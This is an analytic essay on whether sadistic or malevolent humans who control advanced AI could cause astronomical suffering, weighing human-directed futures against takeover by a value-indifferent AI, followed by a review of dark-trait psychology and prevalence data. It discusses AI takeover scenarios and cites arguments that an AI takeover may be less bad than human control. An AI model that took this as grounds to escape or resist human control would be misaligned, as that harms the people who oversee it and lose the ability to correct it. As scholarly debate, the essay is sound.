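# Sadistic and malevolent people as a source of extreme suffering in futures run by humans

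## The argument and the comparison it makes

Some people enjoy the suffering of others, or want it for its own sake. Psychologists study them under the heading of dark traits, which are personality traits that involve disregard for other people's welfare or hostility to it. Some of these people have been tyrants. According to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. A few writers on the long-term future ask what such a person might do with far more powerful technology than Stalin had, especially advanced artificial intelligence.

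Much writing on the dangers of AI treats human control as the thing to protect, for fear that an AI will escape its makers and pursue goals of its own, perhaps killing everyone along the way. The argument from malevolence is that, even if this fear is justified, human control has a danger of its own. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that humans are more likely to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, and that an AI with alien values would not do them. If so, keeping humans in charge preserves a danger that an uncaring AI would not pose.

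### The terms

The danger is a tail risk, an improbable outcome so large that it can account for most of the total harm. Mass killing already follows this pattern. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of deliberate mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68%, so someone in 1800 who prepared only for a typical atrocity would have overlooked the events that caused most of the deaths.

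An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any in history. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. One example would be a regime that keeps trillions of conscious minds in pain on its computers, though nobody knows whether minds on computers can feel pain. The term covers suffering caused by cruelty or by accident, and it applies even to a future in which an enormous majority is happy.

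A misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. In a small real case raised in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, researchers wanted a system to identify tumours, but it learned to identify measuring rulers instead.

A misaligned AI might care somewhat about people, wish them harm, or be indifferent to them. A value-indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, positive or negative, to the welfare of humans or any other sentient being. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik (2014) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that this picture is almost certainly too simple but still useful. He likens humans under a rogue AI to ants on a field where people build an art gallery.

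An intent-aligned AI does whatever the person directing it wants. If Stalin had had one, it would have found his enemies for him. People often use the word "alignment" without making this clear. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an essay by Althaus, quotes a podcast exchange in which the host, Rob Wiblin, distinguishes an AI that does as you tell it, like a good employee, from one that follows the correct ideal values. His guest, Holden Karnofsky, prefers something in between: an AI that does what you would have asked for if you had known everything it knows. Karnofsky does not think this makes the AI safe, because some people would still want to do nasty things however much they knew.

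Finally, a human-directed future is one in which human choices set the course. Examples are a world in which the United States government controls the most capable AI systems and a world under a single ruler with an obedient AI.

### Killing people and keeping them alive

A value-indifferent AI that wanted land, energy and raw materials might kill everyone, because people occupy the land and use the energy. It would not care whether they died in pain, and it would have no reason to do anything more to them once they were dead.

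A ruler who hates his enemies, or who enjoys their pain, has a reason to keep them alive, since the dead cannot suffer. Past tyrants were limited because their victims died, they themselves grew old, and rivals or foreign armies could overthrow them. Advanced technology might remove all these limits. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and with mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind onto a computer, which would let him rule without ever dying. They point out that nobody would be left to hold a dictator's sadism in check.

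A future in which a regime permanently torments people can be worse than extinction. Extinction kills everyone and prevents whatever good the future would have held, but it also ends human suffering. A future of permanent torment prevents much the same good and adds suffering for as long as the regime lasts. This comparison rests on the moral assumption that a life can contain so much pain that it is worse than no life. Someone who believes that any existence is better than none will reject the comparison.

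The comparison also depends on whether people could recover from a cruel regime. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that hardly anything is as bad as extinction, because people who survive under a terrible ruler may yet get a better world and the extinct never can. Another, in a separate exchange, wrote that extinction caused by an AI could be preferable, depending on one's values, to rule by humans willing to inflict severe suffering. The first participant's view is closer to this than it sounds, because it made an exception for eternal torture. That case differs from ordinary tyranny because it involves lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace the ruler or change the values he has imposed. If a cruel regime falls after thirty years, the survivors and their descendants may still get a better world, but lock-in removes that possibility, which is the main reason to prefer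 such a regime to extinction.

### The argument in steps

The pieces come from several authors. In order, they make this argument:

1. Some people want others to suffer as an end, whether from pleasure, from hatred or from a belief that the victims deserve it.
2. Such a person could gain control of advanced AI.
3. The character of whoever holds that control would shape the outcome, up to extreme suffering on a vast scale.
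4. A value-indifferent AI would have no wish for anyone to suffer.
5. So human-directed futures carry a risk that a future under such an AI would lack.

The argument depends heavily on the words "as an end" in the first premise, because gaining complete power and abundant wealth does not remove the motive of someone who wants the suffering itself. Cruelty often has a further purpose, such as extracting a confession or frightening a population into obedience. A ruler who already has complete power and abundant wealth needs these things less, and Davidson suggests that some ruthless people might therefore behave better once they had secured their position.

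Althaus writes in the comments under *Two sources of human misalignment* that the more power technology gives to agents, the more the world will reflect what they want for its own sake. He adds that altruists could bargain with a merely selfish ruler, for example by paying him to adopt a slightly less efficient way of training AI that caused much less suffering. A ruler who values the suffering is much harder to buy off, because he would be giving up something he wants.

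*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds early signs of a shift from natural and accidental harm to deliberate harm in the record since 1800. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen steeply as technology has improved. Natural and accidental harms still dominate, but if they keep shrinking, deliberate harm will plausibly become the main kind left. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the existing record.

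Premises 2 and 3 are worded with "could" and "up to", so they are only claims about what is possible. That is enough for the bare conclusion, but it is easy to satisfy because almost any horror has some chance of happening. The size of that chance is what matters in practice, and the evidence about it is thin. Althaus and Baumann call their specific scenarios speculative. They also consider the evidence fairly weak that malevolent leaders (people whose dark traits are high enough to make serious, deliberate harm much more likely than average) worsen broad dangers such as war and political extremism.

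The fourth premise is only about what an AI would want. An AI could cause a great deal of suffering without wanting any, much as factory farms do without any farmer wishing pain on the animals. Step 5 therefore means only that one source of suffering is missing from the AI's future, not that such a future would contain less suffering overall. The premise also does not cover a misaligned AI that had somehow picked up the hatreds of its makers.

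### The further claim

People who make this argument often also claim that the risk outweighs everything human control adds. That stronger claim needs its own defence. Human control plausibly adds a lot, since most people want friendship, pleasure, play and love, and a future that people direct is more likely to contain them.

A little algebra shows how much more the stronger claim requires. Let *p* be the probability that a human-directed future ends in the catastrophe of premise 3, and let *S* be how bad that catastrophe would be. Let *G* be the average value of the human-directed futures that escape it, and *A* the value of a future under a value-indifferent AI. Steps 1 to 5 establish only that *p* is greater than zero. The stronger claim needs

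(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* < *A*.

Suppose *A* is zero, as it would be if the AI filled the universe with things that neither suffer nor enjoy anything. If *p* is one in a thousand, *S* must be more than 999 times *G*. If the AI's own projects cause suffering, *A* is negative and *S* must be even larger.

People will assign different values to these variables, partly because their moral views differ. Someone who thinks preventing agony matters far more than creating happiness will set *S* very high relative to *G*, and may accept the stronger claim even for a tiny *p*. Someone who cares mainly about how good the future could become will usually reject that claim. Althaus says in *David Althaus's Shortform* that his own concern with malevolence and fanaticism matters much more to people focused on s-risks than to those focused on the upside.

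### Where the idea came from

Tomasik made an early version of the comparison in 2014. He tallied future suffering in arbitrary units for a typical rogue AI and for a "human-inspired" AI, and said he had made the numbers up. For the human-inspired AI, he entered −15 for sadists with access to computing power, remarking that humans are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs. That entry is small next to the −100 he put down for simulations that humans might run because they value them, some of which could contain horrors. His entries sum to −210 for the rogue AI and about −228 for the human-inspired one, but the difference is meaningless given what he called huge error bars.

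In 2020, Althaus and Baumann made malevolent people their main focus. They treated malevolence as a matter of degree and proposed ways to keep highly malevolent people out of power, including tests that a clever liar could not cheat. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours took up the idea in a short profile, *Risks from malevolent actors*, which says very little work on the topic exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had argued that a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asked a related question, whether human values were enough. He wrote that some human hearts would presumably be bad drivers too, and offered Stalin as a candidate. He was mainly interested in how far the values of any two people, even perfectly decent ones, would diverge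 if something very powerful pursued each set to its extreme, rather than in sadism. He also thought that a great many humans would do far better than an AI that maximises paperclips. Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment* took up the line about bad drivers and named malevolence and ideological fanaticism as the two sources.

In a 2025 post, Davidson compared a takeover by a human with a takeover by an AI and leaned towards thinking the AI takeover less bad. Sadism and revenge were among his several reasons. Another was that he expects AI systems to end up with goals that are broadly good by human standards, so the AI in his comparison is mostly not the value-indifferent one of premise 4. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that the question had already been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks. *Long-term risks from ideological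 fanaticism*, a later essay, makes the strongest claim, that the worst futures may come from fanatical or malevolent people misusing intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI.

### Futures without a dictator

The argument does not depend on one person ruling the world, although Hitler and Stalin are vivid examples. A commenter on Davidson's post doubted that even US government control of advanced AI would turn out well. Power could also stay divided among many states and companies, as it nearly always has been. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 74% chance that power will be divided in this way after AI transforms the world.

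Dividing power among several rulers limits what each can do, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Even 1% of the space and matter that civilisation could reach might be enough for people who wanted their enemies to suffer to cause an s-risk. Their neighbours might be unable to stop them, or might not try. North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, has long been able to abuse its population, partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. Other states also hold back out of respect for sovereignty and lack of interest in distant victims.

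Futures in which people keep their offices but lose their influence are at the other edge of the definition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as it replaces human labour and thinking and makes voting and consumer choice less and less effective. At some point in that process the future stops being human-directed, even if nobody can tell exactly when. A sadist who became president after that point would not have the control that premise 2 requires.

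## What sadism and spite are, and how they differ from callousness and ambition

The first premise of the argument is that some people want others to suffer for its own sake. Psychologists measure dark traits rather than that wish itself, and most of these traits have little to do with wanting anyone to suffer. The four they have studied most are narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism, which they call the dark tetrad. All four vary by degree, and labels such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-offs, according to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future.

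### The traits

Narcissism combines self-importance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit people. Its grandiose form involves dominance and inflated self-esteem, and its vulnerable form involves insecurity and envy.

Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of other people with a willingness to use them strategically. In *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025), Regehr, Williams and Buckels measured it partly by asking people whether they sometimes need to mislead others to get things done.

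Psychopathy has two groups of features. The first is callousness (feeling little in response to other people's emotions) and a lack of guilt and fear. The second is impulsive, antisocial behaviour without long-term goals. *What is malevolence?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that the two tend to occur together, because reckless people are usually bad at gaining and keeping power.

Sadism is a tendency to enjoy causing or watching others' suffering. Psychologists used to study it mainly as a sexual disorder or in violent criminals. Most of the research below is about "everyday sadism" in people with no diagnosis or conviction.

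Spite and vengefulness are outside the tetrad. Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone else. Vengeful people are disposed to harm others in return for a perceived wrong, whether or not they lose anything by it. A spiteful person need not feel wronged.

### Four people and what they want

A prison guard who tortures inmates because he enjoys it is sadistic. A shopkeeper who sells at a loss for a year to hurt the rival across the street is spiteful. A developer who has families beaten until they leave the land he wants to build on is callous. A politician who only wants crowds to cheer him is ambitious.

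One way to distinguish their motives is to ask whether each man would be satisfied if he got his result and nobody suffered. The developer would be, since he would not have used beatings if the families had taken money and left. He is callous and probably Machiavellian, and he may cause a great deal of suffering, but he does not want it for its own sake. The politician would be satisfied too, although narcissists can become aggressive when someone threatens their self-esteem. The guard would not be satisfied, because he wanted the suffering itself.

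If the shopkeeper plans to raise his prices once the rival has gone, he is acting for profit rather than out of spite. If he expects no gain, he may want the rival to fail, whether or not the rival minds, or he may want the rival to be miserable. Only in the second case does he want suffering for its own sake. If the rival once cheated him, he may also want revenge.

Some sadists may want only pleasure and use suffering as a means of getting it. If the guard is one of them, a drug that gave him the same pleasure might make the prisoners safe. But people often enjoy a thing because they wanted it. A football fan enjoys a win because he wanted his team to win, and he would not accept a pill in exchange for the result. A sadist could want suffering in the same way. Someone who agrees with the questionnaire item "Hurting people is exciting" could be either kind of sadist. The difference matters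 for the future because only those who want just the pleasure would accept a harmless substitute.

### Wanting pain and wanting defeat

Psychologists define sadism as taking pleasure in others' suffering. Buhler's 2024 essay *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* instead defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, in general or in a particular context. This definition includes someone who wants a murderer to suffer, believing he deserves it, but takes no pleasure in the thought. Buhler chose it because the preference itself seemed most worrying.

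Buhler's definition fits the first premise better, but it makes "sadism" too broad, since few people would call a stern judge a sadist. Calling the broad category an intrinsic preference for suffering and keeping "sadism" for enjoyment is clearer. Someone can also enjoy suffering without preferring that it happen. For example, a man may enjoy a cruel scene, feel ashamed of himself and wish that nobody were ever hurt.

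Buhler also quotes a definition of spite by Macé and colleagues (2023), who drop the requirement that the spiteful agent lose something. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Buhler explains how this differs from sadism by comparing two kinds of utilitarian. Sadism reverses the aim of hedonistic utilitarians, who want people to have more pleasure and less pain, while spite reverses the aim of preference utilitarians, who want people to get what they prefer.

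In practice the two motives usually go together, because people who thwart someone tend to care how he reacts. Buhler suggests several signs of sadism without spite:

- The person hurts people who consent, and their consent does not spoil it for him.
- He inflicts physical pain, not psychological pain.
- He has no interest in thwarting things that he thinks have preferences but no feelings, such as a chatbot.
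- He wants to see the suffering or otherwise be certain of it, and merely knowing that the victim's wishes have gone unmet does not satisfy him.

Buhler thinks that some spite may be worth keeping, because people who will retaliate even at a loss to themselves are harder to bully. A purely spiteful tyrant could be satisfied with killing his enemies, since death frustrates nearly everything they want, but a sadist needs them alive in order to make them suffer.

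### The dark factor

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. In 2018 Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that a single disposition, which they named the dark factor of personality, or D, underlies this pattern.

Researchers find such a factor by giving many people many questionnaires and looking for one unobserved quantity that would explain why the scores correlate. In the simplest version, a person's score on scale *i* is

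*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*D* + *u*ᵢ,

where *λ*ᵢ (the loading) measures how strongly the scale reflects D, and *u*ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that scale. If all the quantities are standardised and the peculiar parts are unrelated to D and to each other, the correlation between two scales is the product of their loadings. Scales with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. The researchers know the correlations and work backwards to the loadings.

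Psychologists arrived at *g*, the general factor of intelligence, in much the same way, after noticing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In both cases, the correlations alone do not prove that there is a single underlying cause. Proponents of D nevertheless think there is one, and that every dark trait is D combined with features specific to that trait.

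Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, tested this claim on German adults by having them divide money with a stranger six times. In one decision, a participant could take 100 points and leave the stranger 50, take 85 and leave the stranger 15, or choose something in between. Someone who gives the stranger's outcome no weight takes the 100, while someone who values each point the stranger loses as much as each point he gains himself takes the 85, because his lead is then 70 points instead of 50. This second choice is a very small act of spite, because he gives up 15 points, worth 30 cents, to deprive a person who has done nothing to him of 35 points.

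The researchers had measured D about 110 days earlier, on average. They then checked whether any of 58 other traits and beliefs, including sadism, improved the prediction of how people divided the money. None improved it meaningfully, in analyses with a median of 2,270 participants.

That is good evidence that D captures how much people favour themselves over others. It is weaker evidence about cruelty, because losing a few cents is not suffering. The test also reduced all six decisions to a single number on a scale from generosity through selfishness to hostility, so a trait that made people hostile would have shown up only as a lower score.

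The definition of D has a similar problem, since it covers people who pursue their own interests while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" harm to others. The developer, who disregards harm, and the guard, who provokes it, could have the same score. D also leaves out parts of the dark traits that don't themselves harm others, such as the vulnerability in some narcissists. *What is malevolence?* recommends looking at the individual traits as well, because D does not fully capture any of them.

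### Whether sadism is just psychopathy

Some psychologists doubt that sadism is a separate trait. *The next distinction without a difference* (Blötner and Mokros, 2023) compared short questionnaires for sadism and psychopathy and concluded that they measure the same thing. *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant* (Blötner, Spormann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with longer questionnaires and samples of 1,076 and 507 people, and reached the same conclusion.

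In the systematic review *Psychopathy and Sadism*, Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026) report that total scores on questionnaires for the two traits correlated at between 0.47 and 0.70. Random error in questionnaires makes such correlations look smaller than they are, and correcting for it raised the estimates to between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean the traits could not be told apart. Bonfá-Araujo, Machado and colleagues (2025) also found substantial overlap in *Testing the distinction between sadism and psychopathy*, which pooled 185 studies with 104,452 participants.

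Sadism and psychopathy overlap much less in studies that do not rely on questionnaires for both traits. The correlation was only 0.24 in one meta-analysis, included in the review by Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues, that measured psychopathy with a checklist filled in by trained raters. Results for sexual offenders conflict. In a Canadian study of 60 imprisoned rapists, one of the 21 psychopaths belonged to the sadistic type, compared with six of the 39 others. In another Canadian sample, 67% of the sadistic offenders scored high on psychopathy. Sexual sadism is also narrower than a general enjoyment of cruelty, so these studies cannot settle how much sadism in general overlaps with psychopathy.

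Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions used to measure these traits. Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues report that sadism correlates strongly with the "meanness" part of one psychopathy questionnaire (0.61 to 0.74) and hardly at all with the "boldness" part (0.10 to 0.18). *Short Dark Tetrad*, a validation of the Polish version of a common questionnaire, notes that several of the questionnaire's sadism items are about enjoying violent or humiliating content. A high scorer might therefore be dangerous, or might only enjoy watching fights.

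### Experiments on cruelty

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for a difference in behaviour. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and let each choose among killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

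Nineteen students chose to kill bugs, and another 19 chose to help kill them. An increase of one standard deviation in sadism was associated with roughly twice the odds of a crueller choice, after controlling for the other three tetrad traits, gender and fear of bugs. Those three traits did not predict the students' choices once sadism was taken into account. The estimate for sadism is very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 3.41 per point on the sadism scale and a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 10.76. The result was no longer statistically significant without the controls for gender and fear of bugs.

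Among the more sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not. The least sadistic students showed no such difference. The students chose their own tasks, so this does not prove that killing caused the pleasure.

In a second experiment, 71 other students played a reaction-time game against an imaginary opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Thirty-two of the students could blast the opponent without doing any work first, and in this group sadism and psychopathy predicted harsher blasts, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 respectively. The other 39 had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast. The number of times they did this chore correlated at 0.40 with sadism and 0.22 with psychopathy.

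Buckels and colleagues concluded that, of the people with dark traits, only sadists would work to hurt an innocent person. This would come close to establishing the first premise, since a merely callous person has no reason to do a letter-counting task for the chance to hurt a stranger. But the evidence is weak. The effect of sadism had a p-value of 0.08 when the researchers controlled for the other traits and gender, and 0.14 when they controlled only for the other traits. Judging by the degrees of freedom, that analysis included fewer than 30 people. In a group this small, a correlation of 0.40 is not reliably different from one of 0.22 either.

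*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) had a much larger sample, of 2,255 people across eight studies. In several of the studies, participants chose how loudly and for how long to play harsh noise into someone's headphones. In another, they decided how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food would have to eat. More sadistic participants were more aggressive, whether or not the other person had provoked them. This held after the researchers controlled for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. More sadistic participants also reported more pleasure during the act, and this pleasure accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression.

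One of the eight studies tested a question like the one about the guard. Chester describes it in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The researchers told some participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and told others that it had been only a little annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed the aggression more than other people did only if they thought the victim had really suffered. If they thought the noise had done no harm, they enjoyed it less than non-sadists did. This is the best laboratory evidence for the first premise, because it suggests that sadists enjoy the suffering itself and not just the noise or the power to make it. It also suggests that a convincing fake might satisfy them, since their enjoyment depended on what they believed about the victim.

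The pleasure was brief, and sadistic participants soon reported more sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover and wonders whether sadists look for another victim to relieve it, as an alcoholic might take another drink. If they do, a ruler with unlimited victims might never be satisfied. But according to *What is malevolence?*, nobody seems to have directly studied whether sadism is addictive.

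### What later studies found

Later research supports the link with aggression. Thomas and Egan (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis*, combined 48 studies with 22,179 participants and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between everyday sadism and aggressive behaviour, equivalent to about 12% of the variation in aggression. This correlation is weak evidence about motive, since people also attack others out of anger or for gain.

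*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) is more informative about motive. Participants read short accounts of people being harmed emotionally. Those higher in what the researchers call affective sadism felt better about the harm and were more willing to inflict it themselves, even after the researchers controlled for empathy. If sadism were only a lack of empathy, that link should have disappeared. However, the effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.17 for pleasure and 0.24 for willingness), and participants only imagined inflicting the harm, with no consequences for themselves.

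Two further bug-grinding experiments, each with 120 people, suggest that callousness matters more than Buckels and colleagues thought. In a 2020 experiment by Lobbestael and colleagues, summarised by Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues, men who scored high on coldheartedness killed slightly more bugs, felt better afterwards and felt less guilty. Coldheartedness did not correlate with how sadistic the men said they were. *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later experiment by Lobbestael and others, in which coldhearted people again enjoyed the grinding more but did not kill more bugs. Only 11% of participants said their pleasure had increased after grinding bugs, and 20% after blasting a person with noise.

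People may also come to enjoy harm that they first inflicted for some other reason. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes a study in which experimenters told participants to start by grinding either one bug or five. Those who started with five had more favourable changes in mood. If this carries over to human victims, which is far from certain, the developer could become more like the guard.

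The most discouraging results come from Regehr and colleagues, one of whom, Buckels, also led the 2013 experiments. They ran four experiments with 191 to 288 participants each. In three, participants moved a stick figure towards a smiling face to see a pleasant picture or towards a frowning face to see an unpleasant one, such as a gory injury. In the second half of the task, they could earn points for choosing the frowning face. Sadistic people needed fewer points to choose it, but so did psychopathic and Machiavellian people.

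In the remaining experiment, where participants could see the pictures before choosing, sadism was the only one of the four traits that independently predicted how many points people needed. Even this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for gender. Regehr and colleagues also measured viewing times in the last two experiments. Sadistic people spent less time than others on pleasant pictures but no more time on unpleasant ones, and the researchers concluded that dislike of the pleasant pictures was probably the main motive. Looking at photographs is very different from hurting someone, but this is not what one would expect of people with a strong desire to see suffering.

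### Which traits matter for the argument

Sadism is most directly relevant to the first premise. The migraine study makes it likely that some people want the victim's pain itself, but the harms in these experiments were noise, hot sauce and the apparent killing of insects, and wanting to inflict any of these is very different from wanting extreme suffering. Vengefulness is also relevant when the avenger wants the wrongdoer to suffer and wouldn't be satisfied with stopping him or getting his money back. Spite is relevant when the person wants their target to be miserable, not just to lose.

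Machiavellianism and narcissism matter mainly for gaining power, because they make people strategic and hungry for status. A ruler with only these traits is the kind who might, as Davidson suggests, behave better once secure. Psychopathy's callousness removes the guilt and pity that restrain most people, which makes any other motive for harm more dangerous, but its impulsiveness probably makes a political career harder.

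The danger therefore comes from people who both want others to suffer and have the patience to reach power, so it matters how strongly sadism and Machiavellianism are correlated. If the two traits were unrelated, one person in 10,000 would be in the top 1% on both. If they followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, about 13 people in 10,000 would be.

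## How common these traits are

To estimate how many people are dangerous, researchers need a fixed threshold, such as a diagnosis, agreement with a cruel statement or a choice to harm someone. A percentile can't show this, because 1% of people are always in the top 1% for sadism, however cruel those people are.

The importance of a given rate depends on how many people hold power. Suppose 1% of people would use complete power to torment others, and a lottery decides who rules. A single ruler would have a 1% chance of being such a person. If 100 rulers divided the world between them, the chance of there being at least one such person among them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, although each ruler would control only a small part of the world. Real rulers do not get their positions by lottery, but the rate in the general population is a sensible starting point.

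### Psychopathy

Everyday sadism is not a recognised psychiatric disorder, so sadism has no agreed threshold and no prevalence figure like those for psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general adult population are psychopaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

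Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary partly because studies measure it differently. Studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or a version of it, gave a combined rate of 1.2%, compared with 5.4% for studies that used other measures. For the checklist, a trained rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items, for a maximum of 40 points. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. The checklist's developers worked with prisoners, and some items are about juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of crimes a person has committed. A cold, careful man with no criminal record would score zero on these items, although he may be more likely than a convict to reach high office. One of the checklist studies, of 224 Canadian men, also excluded anyone with antisocial personality disorder, so it probably missed some psychopaths.

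Most of the other studies used questionnaires, often with purely statistical thresholds. Three of them counted everyone with a T-score above 70. T-scores are scaled to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference group, so 70 is two standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will exceed this threshold, however kind or cruel the group is. A fourth study set the threshold at 65, which about 6.7% would exceed. Rates like these therefore depend heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

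The estimates also depend on who took part. Seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, and their combined rate was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in samples from the wider community and 12.9% in three samples of managers and other professionals. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed sample type and instrument together, only sample type remained statistically significant, though the instrument came close (p = 0.055). The gap between 1.2% and 5.4% may therefore be partly due to the student samples.

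For the general public, 1% or 2% looks like a better estimate than 4.5%. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 adults and found low rates under all of them. Psychopathy is more common in men than in women. The 2021 review estimated rates of 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women from a subset of studies, but both figures are probably too high for the same reasons as the 4.5%.

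None of these studies counted people who want others to suffer, since callousness, deceit and recklessness are enough to reach the threshold for psychopathy.

### Narcissistic personality disorder

The figures for narcissistic personality disorder vary for a different reason. The fourth edition of the DSM, the American psychiatric manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms, which include grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Trull and colleagues (2010) applied these criteria to NESARC, a national survey of American adults. Only the survey's second wave included questions about narcissism, according to *Determining optimal diagnostic criteria through chronicity and comorbidity*. *The Epidemiology of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that this wave consisted of 34,653 face-to-face interviews.

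Trull and colleagues found a rate of 6.2% if at least one of a person's symptoms had to cause trouble at work or in relationships, and 1.0% if every symptom that counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. Both rates are based on the same people's answers. A worldwide meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues (2020) found a rate of 1.9%, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. Its largest sample for this disorder was the American survey, for which it used the 1.0% rate.

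The strict rule is a poor guide to who would be dangerous in power, though it makes sense for a psychiatrist deciding whom to treat. A president who thinks he is a genius, exploits everyone around him and is delighted with his life would not meet the strict rule. He might not meet the looser rule either, since that still requires one symptom to cause him trouble. The 6.2% figure is more relevant here, but it also leaves out narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble.

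### Survey answers about making people suffer

Researchers who study the dark factor have asked people directly whether they want others to suffer. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024), in *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences*, drew on more than 66,000 participants from 38 countries to find out how dark traits relate to voting and ideology. One of the datasets they used is public. It contains the answers of more than 37,000 people to a 16-item questionnaire measuring D, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four of the items bear on cruelty, and these are the raw percentages, without any weighting to match national populations:

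| Statement | Darker answer | Strongly | Less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked got two | Agree | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | Disagree | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

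Taken literally, the first row means that one person in six wants certain people to suffer, apparently for its own sake, and would accept damnation to make that happen.

The wording allows much milder readings. "Some people" could mean a single man who abused the respondent as a child. "Suffer" could mean anything from a humiliating week to a lifetime of agony. A respondent who agrees to go to hell may not believe in it, or may treat the phrase as a figure of speech. The researchers also classify the item under a trait that combines resentment with making excuses for one's own amoral impulses, not under sadism. The item about punches has similar problems, because a respondent may be picturing a bar fight that he expects to win.

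Two of the rows together support a milder reading for at least some respondents. More people said they would like to make someone suffer (16.7%) than denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable (11.8%), so at least 4.9% of respondents expressed the wish without denying the discomfort. That combination fits anger at a particular enemy better than a general taste for cruelty.

Revenge is also a common motive in a more representative sample. In the 2021 German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, about 12% of respondents chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale when asked whether they take revenge for a serious wrong. Much of the 16.7% probably reflects this kind of vengefulness. A vengeful person at least has a limited set of targets, unless he comes to blame a whole nation or ethnic group.

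A person's total score is a better measure of their general disposition than their answer to any single item. More than two million people have taken a version of the questionnaire on the researchers' website, and about 3% of them averaged 4 or more out of 5, a score someone could get by choosing "agree" for every dark statement and "disagree" for every kind one. It would be worrying to put a person who answered that way in charge of anything important. But many of the items are about selfishness and distrust, so the 3% could include many people who have no interest in seeing anyone suffer.

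### Random answers, jokes and concealment

Some survey respondents do not read the questions, and others give silly answers on purpose. In a 2013 Public Policy Polling survey, 4% of Americans surveyed said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Bloggers have since used 4%, half seriously, as a rule of thumb for the share of any sample whose answers are meaningless.

Suppose that 4% of respondents answer a five-point item at random. Two of the five options express agreement, so 40% of these people will appear to agree, which adds 1.6 percentage points to the total. If *t* is the true rate of agreement among everyone else, the survey will show

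0.96*t* + 1.6%.

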